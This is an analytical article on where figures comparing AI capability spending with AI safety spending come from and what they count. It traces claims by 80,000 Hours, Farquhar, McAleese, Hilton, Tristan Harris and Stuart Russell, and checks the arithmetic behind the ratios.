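# Capability-to-safety spending ratios in AI policy debate: where the figures come from and what they count

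## What do the quoted ratios claim, and how do they differ?

A capability-to-safety spending ratio compares spending on making artificial intelligence more powerful with spending on making it safe. Campaigners, researchers and journalists quote such ratios in debates about AI regulation and research funding, usually as evidence that safety gets too little. The quoted figures include claims that safety gets "less than one percent" of AI spending, that capability spending exceeds safety spending by "a thousand to one", "two thousand to one" or "ten thousand to one", and that safety makes up "two percent of research". At face value, the largest of these ratios is about two hundred times the smallest, and the two percent figure does not count money.

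Tristan Harris, co-founder of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, gave a typical version of the ratio on the podcast *Modern Wisdom* in April 2026. He described a "2,000-to-1 gap" between the money going into making AI more powerful and the money going into making it "controllable, aligned, or safe" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026), and credited the estimate to Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Shortform's summary of the episode, *AI Expert Warns* (2026), restates the gap as $2,000 spent on making AI more powerful for every $1 spent on safety. The arithmetic is right, but listeners still can't tell which spending Russell counted.

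### Converting between ratios and percentages

Let N be safety spending and D be capability spending over the same period. The spending ratio is

R = D / N

and the safety share, which is safety spending as a fraction of the two together, is

s = N / (N + D) = 1 / (R + 1).

To go back from a share to a ratio, use R = (1 − s) / s.

A share of 1% is a ratio of 99 to 1, meaning that out of every hundred dollars, one goes to safety and ninety-nine go to capability. A share of 2% is 49 to 1. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 is a share of about 0.1%, 2,000 to 1 is about 0.05%, and 10,000 to 1 is about 0.01%. One percent is ten times as much as a thousandth, though both sound like "hardly anything". If capability spending were $100 billion a year, a 1% share would mean about $1 billion for safety. Safety would get $100 million at 1,000 to 1, $50 million at 2,000 to 1, and $10 million at 10,000 to 1.

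"Less than one percent" also differs from the other figures because it only sets an upper limit on safety's share of spending. It is true whether the real ratio is 150 to 1 or 10,000 to 1. So it doesn't contradict "two thousand to one," which is a much more specific claim and needs much better data.

Some people divide safety spending by capability spending alone, whereas the share defined above divides it by the sum of the two. The two methods give similar results when the ratio is lopsided (1.01% and 1% at 99 to 1) but very different results when the amounts are close (100% and 50% when they are equal).

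Some claims imply a ratio without stating one. On another podcast that month, Harris said that AI safety research organisations received $133 million, "less than the labs spend in a single day", according to the transcript from The Singju Post. If the $133 million covers a year, his claim implies that the labs spend more than 365 times as much, or over $48.5 billion a year. A ratio of 2,000 to 1 would require capability spending of $266 billion for the same $133 million. The two claims can both be true because the daily comparison gives only a minimum, but neither can be used to verify the other.

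### What to ask of any figure

Most disagreements between the quoted figures come down to six questions:

- What counts as safety in the numerator?
- What counts as capability in the denominator?
- Whose money is on each side: public, private or philanthropic?
- Which year and which country does the figure describe?
- Is each side an annual flow or a cumulative total?
- Is it money at all, or a proxy such as papers, staff or computing time?

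A broad denominator counts capital spending, the money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts expected AI capital spending in the United States alone to exceed $600 billion that year. Labs use those data centres to train new models, but also to answer paying customers' queries, and it is far from obvious that answering a query makes AI more powerful. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, separates these uses in an economic model of a lab that splits its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing from customers to safety research does not change when the lab reaches each new capability, but moving it from capability research delays that date. On that view, a denominator that includes every data centre measures the size of the AI industry, which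 may be worth comparing with safety spending but is not the comparison Harris's wording describes.

Whose money a figure counts matters just as much, because the two sides of a ratio often have different funding sources. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post last updated in January 2025, bases its main tally on grants from philanthropic funds. The largest is Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The tally leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which the post estimates separately by multiplying each team's guessed size by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. For four companies, this gives about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Dividing corporate AI investment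 by the philanthropic tally alone therefore omits a sum more than half the size of Open Philanthropy's spending. That sum is probably also counted on the other side of the ratio, because a company's total spending includes its safety staff.

Funding announced by a public agency can include philanthropic money. According to the same post, the US National Science Foundation, a federal agency, announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. Adding the full $20 million to Open Philanthropy's own spending would count that $5 million twice.

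A ratio's date is easily lost when people quote it. On *Modern Wisdom*, Harris said that there is "currently" a 2,000-to-1 gap, but in the other April conversation he called the same number "a stat from 2 years ago". The two-year difference matters because both sides of the ratio have been growing quickly. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017 and another of about $40 million for 2019, though the second covers only donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Country also matters, because comparing American capital spending with worldwide safety grants doesn't give the ratio for either the United States or the world.

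Mixing cumulative and annual figures causes a less obvious error. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since its founding come to about $336 million, roughly seven times what it gave in 2023. Company funding figures are often cumulative too. According to the forum post, OpenAI had raised over $11 billion in venture capital, a sum that built up over years. Dividing a total like that by one year of safety grants makes the ratio several times too high. Even annual figures can include money meant for later years, since a donor may record a multi-year grant entirely in the year of the award. Open Philanthropy did this in 2021 with a five-year, $11 million grant to CHAI, a research centre.

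Some quoted ratios count people as a proxy for money. In the conversation where Harris gave the 2,000-to-1 figure, the host, Sam Harris (no relation), recalled from a documentary film that about 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever a human mind can, and about 200 work on safety. That is a ratio of 100 to 1, or a safety share of just under 1%. The two speakers gave these ratios within a minute or so of each other, and neither seemed to notice a tension, although the ratios differ twentyfold. Both can be correct, because the spending ratio equals the headcount ratio multiplied by the ratio of spending per person. They are consistent if spending per capability worker is twenty times spending per safety worker, which is not absurd given what computing costs. Converting a headcount ratio into a spending ratio therefore requires knowing the spending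 per person on each side.

A ratio based on computing time, by contrast, leaves out staff. On 17 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed public reporting on how labs allocate their computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development computing between 13 and 20 July. If all the rest were capability work, the ratio would be about 16 to 1. That is far lower than 2,000 to 1, but it covers only one company's research computing for one week. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), relayed the company's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models, so the computing share does not measure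 the total effort.

Publications are easier to count than either. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used the research posts on AI companies' websites, but a commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts are on a separate site that the count seemed to miss. Finke suggested that weighting each item by some measure of effort, such as the number of authors, would improve the count. Without weights, a short note counts as much as a year's work by a large team.

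### Narrow and broad meanings of "safety"

Safety spending is the hardest part of the ratio to define because people who work on AI disagree about what "safety" covers. In the narrow sense, it means work to prevent catastrophe from very advanced systems, especially the loss of human control over them. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* explicitly uses this sense, counting research on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival), and excluding fairness, privacy, ethics, disinformation and effects on the labour market.

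The broad sense of "safety" includes much of what the narrow one excludes. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group that tracks scientific publishing, used the broad definition when it measured safety's share of AI research. Its result, reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024), is the source of the "two percent of research" claim. The researchers counted an article as safety research if "subject matter experts would consider [it] highly relevant to the topic", which leaves room for judgement. According to the same report, some people in the field have criticised the widening of the term to include matters such as bias, while others have praised it. The two percent is therefore a share of papers under a broad definition, and a narrow definition applied to the same papers would give a lower number.

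A good deal of work could be counted under either meaning. Robustness research is the study of whether a system still behaves properly when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs, which matters as much for a self-driving car as for a future system that might escape control. Product testing is even harder to classify. Companies check their models for dangerous or embarrassing answers before release, and an accountant could file the cost under safety, quality control or legal protection. Semafor writes that tech companies would argue that safety is built into the work they do. Shortform similarly objects that Harris's figure may miss indirect spending such as internal audits and robust engineering.

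Some work contributes to both safety and capabilities. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* presents OpenAI's method of training models on human ratings of their answers as a for-profit company's contribution to safety. The same method helped turn raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for, so there is no neutral way to divide its cost between safety and capabilities.

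How much can the boundary matter? The forum post's estimate for universities gives an idea. Counting only academics with ties to effective altruism, it arrives at about $220,000 a year. With a generous allowance for other academics whose work bears on safety, the upper bound is $64 million, nearly three hundred times as much. (The post settles on a cautious $1 million or so, before the National Science Foundation's programme.)

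The arithmetic makes lopsided ratios especially sensitive to this. Suppose someone decides that a fraction x of what had counted as capability spending is really safety spending. The new ratio is

R′ = (1 − x)R / (1 + xR).

If 0.1 percent of capability spending is reclassified as safety spending, a ratio of 2,000 to 1 falls to 666 to 1. If 1 percent is reclassified, it falls to about 94 to 1. The same 1 percent would only lower a ratio of 10 to 1 to 9 to 1. A critic of the 2,000-to-1 figure therefore only needs to show that 1 percent of what AI companies spend counts as safety spending. A defender can reply that most of that 1 percent was spent on making the product sell, and the two then disagree more about what "safety" means than about the money.

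### The claims side by side

In the table below, "unstated" means that people usually quote the ratio without that detail. The original calculation, if there was one, may have been more exact.

| Wording | Who is credited | What it counts | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Less than one percent" | Nobody, in the bare phrase | Safety as a share of AI spending | Unstated |
| "A thousand to one" | Nobody, in the bare phrase | Capability against safety; sometimes "resources", not money | Unstated |
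| "Two thousand to one" | Stuart Russell, by Tristan Harris | Making AI powerful against making it controllable, aligned or safe | Unstated |
| "Ten thousand to one" | Nobody, in the bare phrase | Capability against safety | Unstated |
| $133 million, under a day of lab spending | Tristan Harris | Safety research organisations against AI labs | Company spending against funding of unstated origin |
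| "Two percent of research" | Emerging Technology Observatory | Research papers, broad definition of safety | None (papers) |
| 20,000 people against 200 | A documentary film, by Sam Harris | People working on general AI against people working on safety | None (staff) |
| 6% of research computing | Anthropic | One company's computing in one week of July 2026 | None (computing time) |

Another multiple that circulates alongside these ratios compares recommended safety spending with actual safety spending, and does not include capability spending. It is similar in size to "two thousand to one" and "ten thousand to one", so it is easy to mistake for them. Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford, used cost-benefit analysis to estimate how much the United States should spend on AI safety. American policymakers value a statistical life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is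 worth about $100,000 per person. Using this kind of reasoning, Jones recommended a budget of between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion a year. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten) compares that range with actual safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024, which gives a shortfall of roughly 3,000 to 15,000 times.

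## Where did "one percent" and "a thousand to one" come from?

The money-based figures come from the effective altruism movement, where several groups tried to count spending on AI safety. "One percent" probably comes from a 2017 article by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, which put spending on faster AI progress at "over 100 times" spending on safety. None of the tallies and articles in this line of work divides a capability figure by a safety figure to get "a thousand to one", although combining two sets of numbers from February 2017 would have come close.

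These groups wanted to know where one more donor or researcher would do the most good. The size of the safety field matters much more to that question than the size of the AI industry does, so in every ratio below they estimated the safety figure far more carefully than the industry figure.

### The 2017 tally

Total funding for research on the risks from superintelligent machines was "well under $10 million a year" in April 2016, according to 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016). The article, which announced the organisation's first full profile of the problem, gave no figure for spending on AI capabilities.

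Ten months later, Farquhar (2017) published a detailed count, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog. It added up the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. These organisations spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. The total rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some kind of safety programme. Farquhar forecast $10.5 million for 2017 and called the data for that year "a very loose guess".

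Farquhar included projects that described themselves as AI safety work or that people in the field pointed out. If an organisation also worked on other things, Farquhar estimated the AI safety share from its list of projects. Where possible, the tally assigns money to the year of the work rather than the year of the grant. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on catastrophic risks, awarded a round of grants in 2015. Farquhar assumed that the recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

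The count did include some company spending, but not much. Farquhar talked to researchers about how much of their time went to safety and estimated the cost of each full-time researcher at $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At the end of 2016, Google's AI lab DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them new. At that rate, a full year of the team's work would have cost about $1 million.

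Farquhar's tally explicitly excludes mainstream computer science, described as "work outside the AI Safety community, on areas like verification and control". (Verification means proving that a program does what its specification requires.) Farquhar explained that it is much harder to judge whether such work is relevant, and harder still to find its budget. The tally also excludes auditing and transparency research done for other reasons, and policy work on near-term AI.

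Farquhar included outreach, ethics research and rationality training among the field's functions, and thought that the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, might account for more than 10% of all safety spending in 2017. What counted as safety work therefore depended more on membership of a community than on the content of the work, so the total could include a workshop teacher and leave out a computer scientist who proved theorems about software.

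Higher pay also explains some of the growth. Several key researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, and Farquhar noted that a researcher who went from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in this model. The numerator would therefore grow even if that person kept doing the same research.

Farquhar's tally contains no capability figure at all, so it can't be the source of any ratio by itself.

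### "Over 100 times as much"

In the 2017 edition of the 80,000 Hours profile, Robert Wiblin, then the organisation's research director, put worldwide spending on "research and action" to develop machine intelligence safely at $9 million for 2017. He wrote that "over 100 times as much" was spent trying to speed up its development.

One hundred times $9 million is $900 million, which would make the safety share just under 1%. But Wiblin also wrote that "billions" were going into making AI more powerful. Spending of $2 billion would give a ratio of about 220 to 1, or a share of less than half a percent, and $9 billion would give 1,000 to 1. "Over 100 times" was therefore a minimum, well below the ratio implied by the article's own figures. "Less than one percent" repeats Wiblin's claim correctly, but people who shorten it to "one percent" treat the minimum ratio as an estimate.

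Wiblin's figure of $3 million for safety spending in 2015 matches Farquhar's tally, but his $9 million for 2017 is below Farquhar's forecast of $10.5 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* later credited the $9 million to Farquhar's post. The error changes a ratio by only about a sixth, but it shows how easily people confuse the two documents when citing them together.

The capability side is much less clear. Wiblin attached the same footnote number to "billions" and to "over 100 times", and didn't specify in the sentences themselves whether the money was company research, venture capital or government grants. The website American Security Today then reposted the article with the footnote numbers but without the footnotes, so its readers saw the multiple without a source.

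The multiple also seems to have mattered little. 80,000 Hours scored problems for scale, neglectedness and solvability, and Wiblin's entry under neglectedness, which earned 8 points out of 12, lists only "$10m of annual funding". The comparison with capability spending was meant to give readers a sense of proportion, as was another in the same sentence, that the world spends 26,000 times as much on biomedical research.

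The number 100 also appeared in a 2017 forum reply to someone who had asked whether the money for AI safety research would be better spent on AI research. The reply's writer estimated that AI research got "something like 100 times" as much funding as safety, and added that it would be weird to spend only 1% of a project's effort on making sure the project does what it should. The reply cites no source for either number. Its writer may have been repeating Wiblin, who gave the same multiple, but there is no link to confirm this. Unlike Wiblin, the writer did not say "over" 100 times, and moved from a share of funding to a share of effort.

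The reply then quoted Stuart Russell, who argued that AI researchers should treat alignment with human wishes as part of the job, just as civil engineers don't have a separate name for building bridges that stay up. If the field did this, it would have no separate safety budget, and nobody could calculate the ratio.

Rachel Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* also quoted "over 100 times" and the $9 million, while arguing that effective altruism should stop treating AI as a top priority. Sadoff described the $9 million as money for "researching and shaping AI governance", whereas Wiblin had included technical research. Sadoff's main objection was that spending in a parallel field is a poor measure of neglect, because $9 million might or might not be enough regardless of what the industry spends.

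### Tens of millions against billions

By 2022 the safety figure had grown fivefold, and the main text no longer gave the multiple. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), a new edition of the 80,000 Hours profile, put spending on reducing the worst risks from AI at around $50 million in 2020, compared with "billions" for advancing capabilities. People usually mean this comparison when they say that safety gets tens of millions and capabilities get billions.

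Hilton did explain the denominator in a footnote, and acknowledged that the estimate was shaky. It is hard to say which research advances the dangerous capabilities, and whether to count better chips, better data collection, or general improvements that attract more investment later. Hilton started from the most relevant number available, DeepMind's 2020 expenses of about £1 billion, and guessed that DeepMind made up about 10% of worldwide spending on capabilities, which gives £10 billion. As an upper bound, Hilton used the AI sector's total revenue in 2021, about $340 billion, and settled on a range from $1 billion to $340 billion a year.

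Dividing each figure by $50 million gives:

- 20 to 1 for the lower bound of $1 billion
- about 260 to 1 for the scaled-up DeepMind figure, taking £10 billion as roughly $13 billion
- 6,800 to 1 for the upper bound of $340 billion

The footnote gets the first of these wrong. It says that even $1 billion would be "around 100 times the amount spent on reducing risks from AI", but $1 billion is 20 times $50 million. The multiple is right only if safety spending is $10 million. That was roughly the field's size in the 2017 edition, so the sentence may be left over from an older draft, though the mistake could have another cause. The error matters because a ratio of 20 to 1 makes safety's share nearly 5%, so "less than one percent" is false at the bottom of Hilton's range.

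The bottom figure is too low to be a serious estimate of world spending, since DeepMind alone spent more than $1 billion. The top figure is revenue, which covers sales staff, support and profit as well as research. Hilton's middle figure is the only one of the three that tries to estimate spending on capabilities, and it depends entirely on the guess that DeepMind made up 10% of the total. If DeepMind's share was 5%, the ratio doubles to about 520 to 1, and if it was 20%, the ratio halves to about 130 to 1. DeepMind's expenses also include its own safety researchers, as Hilton pointed out, although removing them would hardly change the result.

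80,000 Hours has since moved away from comparing money. It replaced Hilton's article in 2025, as Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours explained in a forum post. In the main text of *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) argues that the problem is neglected because few people work on it. Qureshi cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, but thinks the true number is a few thousand. The article compares this number with the staff of two organisations working on other good causes, the Nature Conservancy and the World Health Organisation, and not with the staff of AI companies.

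Over ten years, 80,000 Hours gave a safety total with no comparison, then "over 100 times", then "billions" with a wide range in a footnote, and then a headcount. Anyone who cites it for a spending ratio should say which edition they mean.

### McAleese's count of grants

Stephen McAleese wrote *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* to help people who wanted to work on safety find funding. It is the most detailed of these counts and, like Farquhar's, gives no figure for capability spending.

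McAleese collected AI safety grants from the databases of the large funds and charted the totals by year, adding the 2024 data in January 2025. The totals rise by about $13 million a year on average. Besides Open Philanthropy's $46 million, the 2023 figures include about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and about $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and projects. The last figure is an estimate based on the fund's total giving of $6.67 million and McAleese's judgment that two thirds of its grants concerned AI. Together the three funds gave about $80 million for AI safety that year.

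Open Philanthropy also gives money to the Long-Term Future Fund, so McAleese removed those grants from Open Philanthropy's total in the chart. The total for 2022 is uncertain because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt that November. McAleese estimated that FTX's charitable fund had granted about $32 million for AI safety between February and August, and warned that some recipients may never have received the money.

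The chart leaves out the largest gift, a $665 million cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. The donation was about twice what Open Philanthropy had granted for AI safety in its whole history. Leaving it out is reasonable if the aim is to measure annual spending, since an institute can hold such a gift for decades. But including it would make 2021 look like an exceptional year for safety funding.

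McAleese mostly recorded money in the year a funder granted it, whereas Farquhar tried to record it in the year researchers spent it. Joining the two series into one growth curve would therefore mix grant years with spending years.

McAleese's separate estimate of $32 million a year for companies depends on guesses about team size: 5 to 20 of DeepMind's 1,722 employees and 10 to 40 of Anthropic's 164. It also doubles salaries to account for other expenses, based on the tax returns of two non-profits. MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and those of Redwood Research, a safety research group, were 3.3 times. Using Redwood's multiple would raise the estimate to about $50 million. McAleese thought the estimate was probably too low because companies such as OpenAI spend far more on computing than non-profits do.

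The chart omits spending by companies, academic research and smaller donors, which McAleese estimates elsewhere at $32 million, $11 million and about $2 million for 2023. Including them raises the total from $80 million to about $125 million. Two industry grant programmes announced late that year, worth $10 million each, would raise it to $145 million, although the recipients can't have spent much of that in 2023. On these figures, adding companies and universities less than doubles the numerator, while Hilton's denominator is uncertain by a factor of 340.

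### Whose money is on each side?

Readers may suspect that these ratios compare donors' spending on safety with companies' spending on capabilities. The table shows what each source counted.

| Source | Safety figure | Capability figure | Year | Kind of money | Ratio from its own numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar | $6.56 million | None | 2016 | Donations, research grants and some company salaries | None |
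| Wiblin | $9 million | "Over 100 times as much"; "billions" | 2017 | Not specified in the main text | Over 100 to 1 |
| Hilton | About $50 million | $1 billion to $340 billion | 2020, with 2021 revenue | Company money on the capability side | 20 to 1 up to 6,800 to 1 |
| *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* | About $80 million from three funds | None | 2023 | Philanthropic, with companies estimated separately | None |

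The suspicion is mostly right about Hilton. Both ends of the capability range come from companies' accounts or sales. The effective altruism movement alone spent about $40 million on safety in 2019, so donors probably also supplied most of the $50 million for 2020. Farquhar's safety figure was more mixed because it included company researchers from the start, but Farquhar didn't compare it with anything.

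The larger gap is government money, which hardly appears on the safety side and is missing from Hilton's capability estimate. McAleese mentions that the British government announced £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI models, but leaves it out of the summary of other funding sources. At roughly $130 million, it would exceed the three large funds' grants for that year, although the figure is an announced amount and not a year's spending.

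McAleese's figures allow two rough comparisons between spending of the same kind. The US National Science Foundation spends about $1 billion a year on computer science research and $10 million a year on its AI safety programme, a ratio of about 100 to 1 that matches the "one percent" figure by coincidence. The $1 billion covers all of computer science, though, and donors supplied part of the safety money. For DeepMind, McAleese put total expenses at about $1 billion a year and the safety team's cost at between $1.6 million and $15 million, which gives a ratio of between 66 and 620 to 1 if everything else counts as capability spending.

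Neither comparison reaches 1,000 to 1, though both still show much more spending on capabilities than on safety. They are crude, and the DeepMind one depends on a guess about a single team, but they suggest that mixing different kinds of money raises the ratio.

### How someone could get to a thousand

The simplest way to derive such a ratio uses two sets of figures that were on the website of AI Impacts, a non-profit that studies the pace and effects of AI progress, in February 2017. One was Farquhar's tally, which AI Impacts reposted that month. The other was its own provisional data on AI funding, which showed equity deals with AI startups worth about $5 billion in 2016 and growing by around 50% a year. Dividing $5 billion by Farquhar's $6.56 million gives about 760 to 1. Extending both figures to 2017, using that growth rate for deals ($7.5 billion) and Farquhar's forecast of $10.5 million,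 gives about 710 to 1.

A speaker might well round that to a thousand. But neither AI Impacts nor Farquhar did the division, and it is not a very good comparison. Equity deals measure what investors put into startups. That includes money the startups would spend in later years, which makes the ratio too high, but leaves out the internal research budgets of companies like Google, which makes it too low. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

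The wording "a thousand times" does appear in a forum exchange about whether safety research takes money away from useful AI. A commenter who built AI systems for a living thought that "the estimate is something like a thousand times as many resources" for development as for safety, if development includes machine learning. The commenter didn't say whose estimate this was, and "resources" might mean money, people or both. Another participant objected to including machine learning, saying that nearly everyone was working on it but that it was not artificial general intelligence, which was getting very few resources.

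The figure can be traced no further back than that source, which gives a round number and no calculation. The number could still be right. Using Hilton's safety figure, a ratio of 1,000 to 1 would require $50 billion a year of capability spending, which is well within Hilton's range but nearly four times the middle estimate.

### Is a narrow numerator fair?

All these counts intentionally include only work aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI. When a reader asked how only 300 people could be working on the problem, Hilton replied that the definition was deliberately strict, excluding people still training for the work and even the time Hilton had spent writing the article. Hilton argued that much ordinary AI safety work has little bearing on existential risk. In biosecurity, by contrast, policies that help against ordinary pandemics often help against the worst ones too. If Hilton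 is right, adding a company's spending on fairness audits to the numerator would make the world look better prepared for a loss of control over AI than it is.

The counts rely on affiliation, which can miss relevant work. A university group working on robustness or transparency may produce results that safety researchers need, even if it has no connection to effective altruism. McAleese cites another writer's rough estimate that tries to allow for this. It discounts academic work heavily for being only loosely related to the risk, but still has universities contributing about as much as the whole effective altruism movement. McAleese was unconvinced and used a much lower figure. Accepting the estimate would roughly double the safety spending counted, which would lower Hilton's middle ratio from 260 to 1 to about 130 to 1 and still leave safety's share below 1%.

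A narrow definition distorts the ratio more when it applies to only one side. Hilton asked which AI research advances the dangerous capabilities, which is the right question for the denominator if the numerator counts only work against the danger. The upper bound of $340 billion is too broad for that purpose because it includes every product the AI sector sold. The forum participant who complained that machine learning is not general intelligence was making the same point more bluntly. Anyone who defines "safety" strictly should define "capability" just as strictly. For 2020, that would mean counting only a handful of labs like DeepMind, and the ratio would be much nearer to Hilton's 20 to 1 than to 6,800 to 1.

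## Who calculated "two thousand to one"?

Tristan Harris credits the figure of "two thousand to one" to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whereas "a thousand to one" has no named source. But no calculation by Russell can be found, so the figure can't be traced further back than Harris's attribution. The ratio may still have been about right for 2024, if capability spending includes data centres and safety spending was about $100 million.

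### What Harris said

The earliest use found dates from March 2026, when Harris was a guest on *The Great Simplification*, a podcast about energy, the economy and the environment. The host, Nate Hagens, mentions that it is Wednesday 4 March, according to The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), and the episode came out on 25 March. StationLM's summary of the episode, *Ending the AI Arms Race* (2026), lists a "2000-to-1 funding gap" among the main points and names Russell as the source.

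Harris's *Modern Wisdom* interview, recorded in March during the South by Southwest festival in Austin, came out on 2 April. In the transcript from The Singju Post, Harris says there is "currently a 2,000-to-1 gap estimated by Stuart Russell". The host, Chris Williamson, summed this up as progress versus safety, and Harris changed it to "power versus safety". Harris then compared the gap to accelerating a car "by 2,000x" without steering. This comparison changes what the number means. A carmaker that spends 2,000 times as much on engines as on steering does not get a car that goes 2,000 times faster, and the steering may work well if it is cheap to build.

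On Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense*, also in April, Tristan Harris called the ratio "a stat that Stuart Russell will often use" and immediately added that it was two years old, according to The Singju Post's transcript. This is a weaker claim than the one on *Modern Wisdom*, because Russell could have been using a statistic that somebody else calculated. An age of two years would date the ratio to about spring 2024, when the latest full year of spending data would have been 2023.

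The ratio also can't be based on the $133 million for safety research organisations that Harris mentioned next. The ratio dates from 2024, and he placed that figure in "October or November of 2025, if I remember correctly".

Harris was plainly quoting from memory. Earlier in the same conversation he put the loss of entry-level jobs to AI at "13% or 16%", after telling Hagens 16% a few weeks before. That is normal in a long unscripted interview, but the 2,000 could be slightly wrong, or Harris could have left out a qualification that Russell attached to it.

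Harris may not have been using the ratio for long. At an event run by AI for Good, a United Nations programme, he had compared people instead of money, citing a 30-to-1 gap between those publishing on capabilities and those publishing on safety. In November 2025 he was interviewed on another podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*. The ratio doesn't appear in the first third of The Singju Post's transcript, although that part covers the race between AI companies and the "trillions of dollars" behind it. This is only weak evidence, since he could have known the figure and not used it.

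### How podcast summaries restated it

Many people read summaries of three-hour podcasts instead of listening, and the summaries of these three episodes differ in how much of Harris's hedging they keep.

Shortform published two summaries of the *Modern Wisdom* episode. In both, it credits Russell directly, although it was summarising what Harris said about him. In the first, Russell "estimates a staggering 2,000-to-1 funding gap". The second opens with "According to Stuart Russell" but presents the $2,000 and the $1 as measured amounts. StationLM's summary of the same episode, like Shortform's first, attributes the figure to Russell as an estimate, in a list of people the speakers mentioned.

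StationLM's summary of *The Great Simplification* goes further, saying that Russell "conducted analysis showing" the gap. An analysis sounds like something a reader could look up, whereas an estimate can be a guess. But the wording is poor evidence that an analysis exists, because software probably wrote the summary from the audio without anyone checking it. The same page misspells the name of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as "Dennis Asabis".

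Summify leaves out the most in its version from *Making Sense*. It writes that for every $2,000 spent on making AI more powerful, "only $1 is allocated to AI safety research". It doesn't mention Russell, that the figure was an estimate, or Harris's remark that it was two years old. "Allocated" also suggests a single budget, but the money comes from many companies and donors who don't coordinate.

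The word "research" is also an addition. On *Making Sense*, Harris spoke of money for making AI safe, and mentioned research organisations only when discussing the $133 million. Summify seems to have merged the two statements. Anyone checking its version would not count spending on product testing and security work, which Harris's wording could include.

StationLM's summary of *Making Sense* mentions Russell for a different statistic. Harris also credited him with comparing AI to nuclear power, where an acceptable risk of meltdown is about one in a million per year.

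### What Russell has compared AI spending with

Russell often talks about the scale of AI spending, but the comparisons he has made on record are to things other than safety spending.

The most useful source is Russell's July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, because it is close to the date that Harris gave for the ratio. Russell (2024) mentioned discussions of investing a trillion dollars in a future generation of data centres. He argued that even this was not much money, since artificial general intelligence would be worth at least $15 quadrillion. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 15,000 to 1, but this compares the value of the technology with the investment in it and doesn't include safety spending.

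Later in the talk, Russell called for a safety research institute with "truly global scale and funding levels", and for companies that would build provably safe AI "on a scale comparable to the unsafe AI companies". So he wanted something near parity between safety and capability spending, but he did not say how far the world was from it. A 2,000-to-1 figure would have fit naturally there if he had one ready.

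The talk also makes it less clear what Russell would count as safety spending. He thinks "making AI safe" is the wrong goal, because it assumes that someone else supplies the system and safety researchers then fix it. He would prefer systems that are safe by construction. He compared the current approach to an aviation industry that gave up on aeroplanes and bred larger and larger birds to carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because in tests they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. Such an industry could spend half its budget on taming birds, and so have a high safety share, without returning to aeroplanes. For the systems Russell wants, building them and making them safe would mostly be the same expense.

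"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024, also fits Harris's date, and Russell is a co-author (University of Oxford, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, 2024). The paper doesn't contain the 2,000-to-1 ratio either.

Russell's later interviews contain larger and more specific spending figures. *Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks* (2025), a summary of a podcast from that October, puts companies' investment in general AI at about $500 billion in 2024, possibly doubling in 2025. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives those four companies' total capital spending in 2025 as about $410 billion. The industry could hardly have spent more than that on general AI alone a year earlier, so the summary's years look wrong.

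The figures make more sense if they are one year out, with $500 billion for 2025 and a trillion for 2026. That would match what Russell said on *The Diary of a CEO* in December 2025, a week after Harris's interview on the same podcast. According to TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, he put the next year's budgets for general AI at $1 trillion, or 50 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. (That implies a cost of about $20 billion for the Manhattan Project, presumably in today's money.)

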